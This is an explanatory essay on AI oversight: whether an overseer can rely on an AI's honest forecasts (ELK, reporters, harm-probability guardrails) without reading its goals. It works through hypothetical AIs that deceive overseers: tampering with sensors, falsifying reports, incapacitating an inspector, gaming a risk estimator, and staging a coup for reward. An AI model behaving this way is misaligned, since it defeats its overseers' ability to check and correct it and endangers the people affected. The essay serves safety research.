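# Reading an AI's predicted consequences as a substitute for reading its goals

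## What is the difference between reading an AI's predictions and reading its goals?

One way to keep a powerful AI system safe would be to find out its goals and run it only if they are acceptable. Another would be for an overseer (the person or group who decides whether the AI's plans go ahead) to extract the AI's true forecast of a plan's consequences before it acts, and to approve or reject the plan on that basis. The substitution argument is that this second method is enough, so nobody needs to read the AI's goals. Its setting comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe.

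To see the difference, suppose an AI manages a factory. It monitors the sensors, the order book and the accounts, and proposes plans to the factory's owner, such as changing a supplier, rebuilding a production line or dropping the night shift. A plan is a proposed sequence of actions, and it may leave some choices until later. The owner is the overseer, and no plan goes ahead until she agrees. She uses an AI because it understands the machinery better than she does.

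### What goes into a choice

An agent's choice depends on what it expects and what it wants. A man who takes an umbrella probably expects rain and wants to stay dry, but he might instead expect sun and want shade. Philosophers call these beliefs and desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction to machines, where an AI's models of the world correspond to beliefs and its goals to desires. He suggests that even a thermostat has something of both, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

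Both have numerical versions. Credence is the probability that an agent gives to a statement, and utility measures how much it prefers one outcome to another. On the textbook account, an agent picks the plan *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it carries out plan *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Reading an AI's predictions means reading P, whereas reading its goals means reading U, including for outcomes that have not yet come up in any plan.

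Very different pairs of P and U can produce the same choice. Suppose the factory AI proposes to switch off the paint shop's ventilation at night, which saves 100 units of money. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the painters falling ill, and *c* the weight it puts on their illness, in the same units. It favours the plan whenever *p* × *c* is below 100. If it thinks illness very unlikely (*p* = 0.01) and cares a good deal about it (*c* = 5,000), the product is 50. If it is nearly certain the painters will fall ill (*p* = 0.9) and hardly cares (*c* = 10), the product is 9. It proposes the plan in both cases, so the owner can infer from the proposal only that the product is below 100.

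If she could read *p* and found 0.9, she would reject the plan, whatever *c* was. A reading of 0.01 would reassure her only as far as the AI's forecasts are accurate. If she could read *c*, she would learn how this AI is going to treat the painters' health in every plan it makes.

An agent's failures are as ambiguous as its successes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid may miss its target and still act sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. To study the agent's goals, the researchers therefore had to read its beliefs. They trained probes, small classifiers that recover information from a network's internal activity, on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They used the probes to reconstruct the model's own picture of the grid, which the paper calls a cognitive map, and then checked whether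 the model's moves made sense on that map.

Philosophers have posed the same puzzle about people. Chalmers cites David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. A year earlier, Donald Davidson had posed a harder version in which the interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. In both versions, the interpreter must work out beliefs and desires together. Chalmers thinks AI safety needs both too, since an AI that believes a war has broken out is very different from an AI that has a war as its goal. The substitution argument works only if an overseer who just has to approve or reject plans can do so by reading the AI's beliefs alone.

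### The genie with a preview

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished between oracles, which only answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own. He thought the safety of being able to order a genie to stop was mostly illusory, because a genie whose final goal was to carry out its current command would ignore the order. He also considered a genie with a preview, which would show its user the main features of the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before acting.

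Later in the book, Bostrom has an oracle provide the preview. People who have written the code for a sovereign ask the oracle what would happen if they ran it. The oracle provides pictures of the future, estimates of how many sentient beings will live and how well, and even biographies of a few individuals. If the future looks disastrous, they scrap the code. Bostrom favors using such a preview if one is available, but he would rather give the reviewer a simple veto, usable a few times, than the power to adjust every detail.

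He mostly took the preview's accuracy for granted. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on genies, raises a different worry. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie has to summarise. If it misunderstands its user's values, it may leave out the detail that would have made her refuse, because it doesn't suspect that the detail matters to her.

That is a real problem when the genie chooses what goes into the summary, but much less of one when the overseer already knows what she cares about and can ask about it directly, as in ARC's example.

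### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together in ways too complicated for its owners to follow, so an AI operates it. The owners can watch the room through a camera.

The AI has a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. Another part of the AI, the planner, then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage would get a high rating. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep this setup simple. Their planner could be a brute-force search, and it fixes all its actions at the start, whereas a realistic vault would act, observe and plan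 again. They do not think these details affect the basic problem.

People rate the footage, which can look right even when the diamond is gone. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI might even help him, because its training rewarded good-looking footage, and helping him earns the same reward as stopping him.

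More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues recommend careful, independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think something has gone wrong if the owners must keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a person to look only adds another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI running the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

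Still, the predictor has to get the footage right. Suppose it forecasts a steady image of the diamond because a photograph will cover the lens. The photograph must then be represented somewhere in its computation, or it could not have forecast the image so accurately after a long and complicated sequence of actions. This is latent knowledge, which the model has worked out internally but does not show in its ordinary output, the video. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report this knowledge, including what the overseer cannot check.

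ARC proposes a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation and trained to answer the overseer's questions from that computation. Much of the reporter's task is translation. The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while the owners think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". A good reporter uses the coordinates to answer in the owners' terms.

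Now the owners can ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Take a plan that stops the robber, a plan that leaves a fake in the diamond's place and a plan that covers the lens. All of them may lead to the same footage and the same high rating. An honest reporter answers "yes" for the plan that stops the robber and "no" for the others. (How to get an honest reporter is a hard problem of its own.)

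One question can expose many different plans because it is about the result they share. The owners do not have to guess the trick in advance or understand it afterwards. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra, one of its authors, allowed for a theft that uses technology beyond human comprehension. The AI might be unable to explain the method to anyone in a reasonable time, but people could still understand the statement "the diamond is no longer in the room". The question covers only the diamond, so a plan that kept it in place but injured a guard would pass. The owners would need another question to detect the injury.

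Christiano and colleagues write that questions about the diamond or the camera refer to "objective properties of the outside world", unlike claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". People know what it means for a camera to show what is really in the room, and they can say what would make an answer true without a theory of machine minds. The evaluators would not have to understand anything else about the AI's mental state.

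The factory has the same structure. The predictor forecasts what the owner's instruments will show, and the planner looks for plans under which they show low costs and healthy staff. A plan that switched off the ventilation and recalibrated the air-quality gauge would look excellent on those instruments. The question "Will the painters be breathing clean air?" asks about the air itself rather than the gauge reading. Christiano and colleagues also describe a factory that AIs are building in Tanzania, which is so complicated that people cannot tell whether it will make nanodrones to kill everyone. Those people also lack an ordinary fact about what a building is for.

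### Why goals look harder to read

A goal is what an AI's choices are directed at across situations, including ones it has not yet met. It is unclear where in a trained network to look for one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes up to 1,000 linear networks, each trained on one of two artificial sorting tasks. The researchers then used a classifier on the raw weights to try to identify which task each network had learned. It failed, and a non-linear classifier did no better. The paper's explanation is that goals are "multiply realizable", meaning that many different internal arrangements serve the same goal, so no single feature of the weights identifies it. The experiment is small for such a general conclusion. A sorting task is a very simple kind of goal, and the failure of one method on raw weights does not show that there was nothing to find.

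Recent evidence also supports the other side. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming jobs to do in order. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose output reveals which job comes next. A description decoded from those heads three tokens (word fragments) before the model began a job matched what it went on to do more than 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same job there, in different code.

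So an overseer can read something like a goal, at least in this setting, but that goal is the next item on a list in the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps no lasting record of the goal and works it out again from the prompt as it goes. The goal also has no single fixed location. When they cut off the 122 heads from the task and the code, the model still did most of its jobs, and its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. An overseer cannot learn from any of this what the model would favour in a situation that no prompt has described.

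All the evidence so far may also fit more than one goal. Astral Codex Ten describes a robot trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket. If strawberries were the only red things around during training, and the bucket was the brightest source of light, the robot may have learned to throw red things at bright lights. The two goals lead to the same movements in the strawberry patch, but to different ones when the robot meets a man with a red nose near a streetlight.

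The factory AI might likewise favour low costs, or it might favour reports that please the owner. If every plan so far has both kept costs low and produced pleasing reports, she can't tell from its record which goal it has. The difference may first matter in a year when costs rise and the reports are easy to falsify. To read the goal, she would have to learn today what the AI would do in that year, whereas a forecast for tonight's ventilation plan covers only one building on one night.

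Forecasts are still not easy to extract. Christiano and colleagues note that if a single neuron represented the presence of the diamond, one could simply look at that neuron. The hard cases are those in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internal state. An interpreter can then invent the structure he hopes to find, whether he is looking for predictions or goals. In the paint shop example, though, the owner at least knows what a correct answer would be, because the air will either be clean tonight or not.

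## Why might true predictions make the AI's goals irrelevant?

Suppose the factory owner could get a correct answer to her question about the air, and to any other question she thought to ask about a plan. She would still not know what the AI wants. The substitution argument for managing without that knowledge has seven steps:

1. The owner objects to a plan because of what it would bring about, such as sick painters or a burnt-out motor.
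2. Before anyone carries out a plan, the predictor forecasts what will follow from it, including things her instruments will miss.
3. A reporter answers her questions from that forecast.
4. The answers tell her how likely the plan is to end in something she would reject.
5. She lets a plan go ahead only if that likelihood is very small.
6. The AI's goal can affect the factory only through plans that she has let go ahead.
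7. So no goal can make unacceptable outcomes more frequent than her limit allows, and she does not need to know which goal the AI has.

On this argument, an AI's motives don't matter if it truthfully predicts the consequences of its plans. An owner who caught a human manager planning to gas the painters would dismiss him even if nothing came of it, mostly because of what he might do next. The argument implies that she could keep him if his predictions were true, because she would ask the same questions about the consequences of his next plan before approving it.

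Her decision in step 5 is a simple rule. Let H be any outcome that the overseer would reject, P(H | *a*) the reported probability of H if plan *a* goes ahead, and ε the highest probability she will tolerate:

Carry out plan *a* only if P(H | *a*) ≤ ε

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a checker of this kind, called a guardrail. One AI estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will lead to harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The check is the same whether the other AI is a narrow tool or a powerful agent with aims of its own.

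A fixed limit on the chance of harm can block actions that would reduce harm when doing nothing is also dangerous. If the paint shop's ventilation is already failing, with a 5% chance of foul air tonight, a 1% limit blocks even a repair that would cut the chance to 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this by comparing the chance of harm if the system acts with the chance if it abstains. They also treat giving an answer as an action that needs checking, which matters for step 6 because a proposal could mislead or frighten the owner before she has approved anything.

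### Three plans for the paint shop

Solvent vapour in the paint shop has to stay below 50 parts per million (ppm), and the owner sets ε at 0.01. The AI has three plans for the night. For simplicity, suppose the AI is certain what the gauge will read, and the air is foul whenever the gauge is wrong. P(H | *a*) is then the probability that the gauge is wrong.

| Plan | Saving | Predicted gauge reading | Probability that the gauge is right | P(H \| *a*) | Owner's decision |
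|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the fans off and recalibrate the gauge | 100 | 5 ppm | 0.02 | 0.98 | Reject |
| Run the fans at half speed | 60 | 30 ppm | 0.995 | 0.005 | Approve |
| Run the fans at full speed with a new motor | 20 | 15 ppm | 0.999 | 0.001 | Approve |

If she had only the gauge readings, she would switch the fans off, because that plan has the lowest reading and saves the most.

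Suppose two AI managers make the same forecasts, but one is loyal to the owner and the other is not. The loyal one counts sick painters as a loss of 5,000, so it values switching the fans off at 100 − 0.98 × 5,000, or −4,800. It values half speed at 35 and the new motor at 15. It proposes half speed, and the owner agrees. The disloyal one counts sick painters as a loss of 10, so it values the same plans at about 90, 60 and 20. It proposes switching the fans off. The owner refuses, so it proposes half speed, and she agrees.

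She ends up with the same plan whether her manager is loyal or disloyal. The refused proposal is a clue to which kind she has, but a disloyal manager that expected the refusal would have proposed half speed from the start and left no clue.

The two managers agree only because both like savings and so rank the two safe plans in the same order. A manager that wanted to ruin the owner would propose the new motor, or something harmless but expensive that is not in the table. The rule would still protect the painters, but the owner would get a worse plan. The rule guarantees that the plan is acceptable, and the AI's goal still determines which acceptable plan the owner gets.

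### Why the limit holds for any goal

The same reasoning works for any number of plans. Call the planner's goal G, and let w(*a*) be the share of all the plans carried out that are plan *a* when the planner has that goal. The shares add up to 1. The rate of unacceptable outcomes is then:

R(G) = Σ w(*a*) × P(H | *a*)

The rule lets through only plans for which P(H | *a*) is at most ε, so:

R(G) ≤ ε × Σ w(*a*) = ε

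The goal affects only the shares used in the average R(G). Every number being averaged is at most ε, so R(G) is also at most ε, whatever the goal.

Goals can still make a difference below the limit. If the loyal manager's plans usually carry a 0.1% risk and the disloyal one's always carry exactly 1%, both obey the rule, but the disloyal manager will cause ten times as much harm. The disloyal manager can also choose which harm to risk. A 1% chance of headaches and a 1% chance of an explosion both pass, so the owner would want a much smaller ε for explosions.

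The limit also applies to each plan separately, and risks add up across plans. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested guardrails in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), using a kind of slot machine with ten arms and unknown payoffs. An agent played for up to 25 rounds and favoured the arms it expected to pay most. If a payoff went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended. Seeking high payoffs therefore made the agent more likely to cause harm, which the researchers compare to a firm whose profits conflict with safety.

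The guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. In one version, the researchers gave it the true payoff rule, so its estimates were exact. There were almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but there were many when it was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a risk of 0.1 in every round gives a 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93, chance of at least one explosion over a full 25-round game.

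If each plan has at most an ε chance of an unacceptable outcome, the chance of at least one such outcome over *n* plans is at most *n* × ε. To keep this limit at 5% over 25 plans, the owner needs an ε of 0.002, and an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day would need a far smaller one. The experiment is a small example of the rule restraining an agent whose aim conflicts with it, though all the agents had the same aim and the harm was easy to define.

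### What the owner has to assume

The proof treats the numbers that the owner sees as the real chances. That requires four assumptions.

The reports must match the predictor's own estimates. A reporter that gave the conclusion a person would draw from the gauge would assign the recalibration plan a tiny probability of foul air, and the owner would approve it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in their 2024 paper. In one theory, H means that harm has occurred, and in another it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data don't favor the one the owner needs. The theories make different predictions when somebody tampers with the records, which is when she most needs the right one.

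The predictor must also be calibrated on the plans the planner actually proposes. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that about one in a hundred of the plans it rates at 1% risk goes wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 plans a 1% risk each, and ten of them would be disasters. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on the thousand, but if the planner can recognise those ten and proposes only them, every plan the owner approves will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

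Bengio and colleagues study a predictor that is unsure which theory of the world is true. They compare the theories that fit the evidence to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the right member, so guaranteeing safety would mean following whoever predicts the most harm. Since some theories are more plausible than others, their guardrail looks for one that predicts serious harm and is still credible. They prove that with enough independent observations, the guardrail's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true value, provided the true theory was among the candidates from the start. If the observations aren't independent, they get a similar bound that holds only with a chosen probability. At its most cautious settings, however, the guardrail in the slot-machine experiment rejected almost every action.

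H must cover everything the overseer would reject if she were fully informed. In the table, H covers only the air, so a plan that locked the fire exits at night would pass.

Finally, *a* must specify what will be done. "Run the fans at half speed until six" more or less does this, but "Manage the ventilation as you see fit this month" leaves most of the decisions to the AI. Predicting the consequences of the second plan requires predicting the AI's choices, which depend on what it wants, so the owner is still indirectly asking about its goals.

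### Does a planner have to foresee the harm it does?

Another point in the argument's favour is that a planner steering towards harm must be able to tell which plans would cause it, and this is what the overseer wants to learn.

Suppose the vents have 1,000 possible settings, and three of them fill the paint shop with fumes. A manager choosing at random would pick one of those three on four nights running about eight times in a hundred billion. If the AI does so, something has almost certainly sorted the settings by their effect on the air. Bengio and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about intention. They think intention is hard to be sure of but leaves a statistical trace, in that an agent reliably reaches an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. They call such an outcome a "needle in a haystack" and argue that finding it reliably takes a search guided by some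 signal of getting closer.

There is mathematical support for this in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can take on many different goals, each a sequence of sub-goals, and that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who can see how the agent acts for each goal can work out what each action leads to in its environment, and how often. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. Its choice shows which way is more likely to work, and many such choices together pin down the probabilities. The error in a recovered probability P̂ is limited by:

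|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, *n* is the longest sequence of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its worst failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error in estimating P from the agent's behaviour is at most about 0.11. If the agent can handle sequences of 5,000 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.01. So the longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate the model of the world that can be recovered from its behaviour.

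The researchers also tried a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This gives the substitution argument only limited support. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe in full, but the owner's questions are mostly about things out of sight. It also allows large relative errors about rare events. For an event with a true probability of 0.001, the same *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1 allow an error of nearly 0.007, so a capable agent could behave as though such an event never happened. Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model. They do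 not claim that the agent uses it to plan, or make deeper claims about what the agent knows.

Some agents may do harm without any model of the outcome. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider agents whose goals must all be met by their next action. They construct one that is optimal whatever the probabilities in its environment are, so observers can't infer those probabilities from its behaviour. A habit can likewise guide behaviour without a model of the outcome. Suppose training rewarded the factory AI for using less power when electricity was expensive, and it learned to switch off the fans whenever the price jumped. One night the price jumps while the painters are at work, the AI switches off the fans, and the painters fall ill. The AI responded to the price and had no representation of the effect on the painters.

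Christiano and colleagues think ELK also applies to systems with no separate predictor, as long as training has given them some knowledge that helps them do well. One of their informal signs of knowledge is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks a fact and, by doing so, helps the model perform better. The fan habit has such a feature tracking the price but none tracking anyone's health, so ELK could elicit nothing about the painters from it.

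The owner may still be safe, because her rule does not require the planner to foresee anything. A separate predictor can examine the proposal to turn the fans off during a shift and work out what will happen to the air. This may even be easier than catching a schemer, which would look for the predictor's blind spots. If the predictor also misses the danger, the rule fails, but reading the AI's goals would not have saved the painters either, because this AI had no goal concerning them. The safety guarantee that Bengio and colleagues offer in 2026 also does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes like this, caused by too little data or computing power.

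Habits are more troublesome when training selected them for a harmful effect. Suppose the factory AI earned more reward in months when the owner heard fewer complaints. Training might have left it with a habit of scheduling safety meetings when nobody could attend. Complaints would fall reliably, as if someone had planned it. But the search for a way to suppress them happened during training, and the AI may have kept only the resulting habit. A reliable harm therefore shows that some process was sensitive to the outcome, but it doesn't show that the AI is.

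The claim that harm requires foresight holds for an agent that compares plans by their consequences, but it may fail for one that repeats what training rewarded. An AI that only repeated its habits would probably do badly in an unfamiliar factory, where it had to work out for itself how to achieve a distant result. To do harm there deliberately, an agent would need much more of the knowledge the owner is trying to elicit.

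### How ARC meant to use the answers

According to Paul Christiano, ARC hopes to train AI systems based on how much overseers like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the AI knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. When the AI understands something the overseers don't, they would use ELK to learn the key facts before deciding whether they like an action.

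The overseers would judge each plan themselves and ask the AI only for facts. They could use their verdict to block a plan, as the factory owner does, or only to train the AI, in which case nothing would block what it did afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the larger scheme with what they call a silly example. An AI named Cakey learns to bake by getting a score from 1 to 10 for each cake. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give it tens forever. To avoid this, the researchers would try to obtain Cakey's skills and knowledge without training it to seek high scores. They would search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. The most useful instructions might include a model of the world that nobody can understand, so ELK would translate it into familiar concepts such as whether people are alive. The same people would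 then score predicted futures, mostly by whether humans stay safe and keep their options open, and leave the harder judgements to people in the future. A new AI would learn from those scores.

Christiano and colleagues saw problems at every stage but thought that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) contained much of the difficulty. They also expected the people doing the scoring to need only mundane, unambiguous facts. In the abstract of a talk about the report, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge even in the most straightforward cases "would go much of the way" towards deploying powerful AI safely. The approach was attractive partly because it let them set aside many other problems. Their list of these includes the complexity of human values and the meaning of "agency", though they expected some of the listed problems to come back as the work went on.

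*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) does not claim that goals would stop mattering altogether. It distinguishes outer alignment, which means finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, from inner alignment, which means getting an AI that pursues that reward rather than just behaving well during training. The report says that a worst-case solution to ELK, one that works however training shapes the model, could form part of a full solution to outer alignment. For inner alignment, the stated hope is only for substantial progress. Even if everyone carried out the Cakey scheme perfectly, the final AI might behave well in training and seek power once deployed. The report says the techniques needed for ELK would probably help with this too, since both problems require training to favour an honest model over a dishonest one that scores just as well. But the scheme ends with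 a newly trained AI, whose goals matter unless someone also checks each of its plans.

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. These were his own figures, and the report notes that its authors disagreed. Since then, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has proved that training on feedback about an agent's behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect.

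## Can honest predictions be had without first knowing what the AI is trying to do?

The factory owner's rule works only if the reporter's answers match what the predictor has computed. The obvious way to get such a reporter is to train it on cases she can judge herself. She picks nights when the AI's plans were simple, investigates each one until she is sure, labels it "clean air" or "foul air", and rewards the reporter for matching her labels. Then she hopes its answers will stay truthful when the plans get too complicated for her to judge.

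Christiano and colleagues think we could get honest predictions without first knowing what the AI is trying to do. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. But they also describe another reporter that would do just as well in training and then fail on complicated plans.

### Two reporters with the same score

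They describe both reporters using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact, such as whether the fans are on, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Anyone who knows the values of some nodes can calculate probabilities for the rest.

Suppose the predictor uses a very large Bayes net. It fills in the readings so far and the proposed actions, computes how likely everything else is, and uses the result to predict what the instruments will show. The net might have nodes for the solvent molecules in each cubic centimetre of air and for every setting in the gauge's software. The owner has a smaller net in her head, with one node for the air, one for the gauge, and an arrow from the air to the gauge. When she labels a night, she infers what the air was like from the plan and the readings.

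The direct translator gives what the predictor believes in the owner's terms, by calculating her nodes from the predictor's nodes. To answer a question about the air, for example, it adds up the molecules. The human simulator takes from the predictor only what the owner would see, which is the plan and the forecast readings, and imitates her reasoning to work out what she would conclude from them.

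| Plan for the night | Forecast gauge reading | Actual air | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fans at full speed | 15 ppm | Clean | "Clean" | "Clean" |
| Switch the fans off | 120 ppm | Foul | "Foul" | "Foul" |
| Switch the fans off and tape over the gauge in plain view | No reading | Foul | "Foul" | "Foul" |
| Switch the fans off and alter the gauge's software in a way she can't follow | 5 ppm | Foul | "Foul" | "Clean" |

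The two reporters give different answers only about the last plan, which the owner can't use for training because she would label it wrongly herself. They get the same score on everything she can label correctly, so training on that score doesn't favor the direct translator.

If she makes mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose she mislabels ten of 1,000 nights because she always forgets that the gauge reads low in cold weather. A perfect human simulator copies the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

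Christiano and colleagues tried to find better training data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague watching the camera, and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws, each person thinks of only three, and the operator exploits one that the colleague missed. The colleague finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the colleague gets the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough colleague, who checks all 100 flaws, gets the label right and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

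AI assistants could teach people more physics so that they could label more cases. Christiano and colleagues worry that the predictor might still learn some things much more easily than anyone could explain them. A reporter that imitated the best-informed humans would then give wrong answers whenever those humans were fooled.

### The reporter has an aim too

The owner now has to ask whether the reporter is trying to say what is true or what she would rate as true. The substitution argument was supposed to let her avoid such questions about what an AI is trying to do. Her labels fit both aims, just as the factory AI's record fits both a preference for low costs and a preference for pleasing reports.

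A reporter can be "trying" to do something without wanting anything. A direct translator, for example, could be a fixed formula that turns one set of numbers into another. The important question is what the reporter's answers track on nights that nobody has labelled, and the same question made the planner's goal hard to read.

Still, whether the reporter is honest is an easier question than what the planner is trying to do. The planner could have almost any goal, and the owner would need to know how it would act on that goal in every situation. With the reporter, she can concentrate on whether its answers follow the facts or her opinion of them, and she knows which of the two she wants.

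But the reporter can cause trouble without aiming to harm the painters. If it is a human simulator and the planner searches for plans that get good answers from it, the search will favour plans that fool the owner, leaving her no better off than when she had only the gauge.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues make this problem precise with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

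The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't reward the AI according to whether the sun really shone, and the diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to reward.

The definition of honesty depends on the agent's own beliefs. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, for every alternative *y*′:

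Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes)

Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world, so an honest answer is the agent's best guess, while a truthful answer is one that is correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record is honest when he repeats the linesman's call, even if the call is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable and informed agents. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to get honest ones.

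A best guess would not be enough for the factory owner, however. She accepts at most a 1% chance of foul air, but an agent that puts the chance at 40% would still honestly answer "yes" to "Will the air be clean?" She would have to ask whether the chance is below 1%.

The difficulty comes when the agent leaves its training environment. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if it does as well as possible in all of them. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent does as well as possible on the training objective during training, but then competently pursues a different objective in new situations and does very badly on the original one.

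Now suppose an evaluator rewards the agent's answers according to the evaluator's own best guess about the truth. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere. Suppose also that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training situations. Then, by the theorem, training may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe rather than one that answers honestly. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator. It is the same as ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

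The proof compares two objectives:

- U = 1 if the answer is the best guess about the truth, and 0 otherwise
- Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise

During training, the evaluator's verdict is always the best guess about the truth, so exactly the same answers maximise both U and Ũ. An agent that maximises Ũ everywhere therefore gets a perfect score on U in training, and the training method might return it. But when the evaluator is mistaken, the agent repeats the mistake and scores zero on U.

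A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, like the owner's error about cold weather, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because the dishonest answer earns more. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the agent can't predict them and may still do best by telling the truth.

### What could still produce an honest reporter?

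*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title might suggest. Its theorem shows that one kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not how often that training would fail. A method that produced honest reporters 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The conclusion is also close to the assumption that the developers can't rule out any capable agent. The proof adds that perfect feedback in training doesn't let them rule out the dishonest agent, which ARC had argued informally in 2021.

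Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and use the same names for them. But the owner's predictor might have no single variable for clean air.

The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Two agents that give the same answers may work differently inside, so developers who could look inside might be able to favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that they needed information beyond behaviour, and they considered changing the training score to penalise the human simulator more heavily.

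One idea was to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But if the predictor is very large and represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, those definitions could keep getting longer while the model of the person stays the same size.

Another idea was to penalise a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator can answer as soon as the diamond's fate has been computed, whereas a human simulator seems to need the final footage. The counterexample is a competent robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear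 that the owners will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point answers earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers penalising computation time a more promising approach. A direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas a human simulator has to reason through the owner's whole Bayes net. The paper does not rule out that some set of training questions would make honest answers require less computation than simulated ones, though it does not identify such a set. Experiments on reading beliefs from inside real networks provide separate evidence.

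### A predictor with no stake in the answer

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on his Scientist AI programme, Yoshua Bengio proposes building a predictor that has no goals. He models it on the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone. A good enough simulator of those laws would forecast a plan's effects without favouring any outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build something like this.

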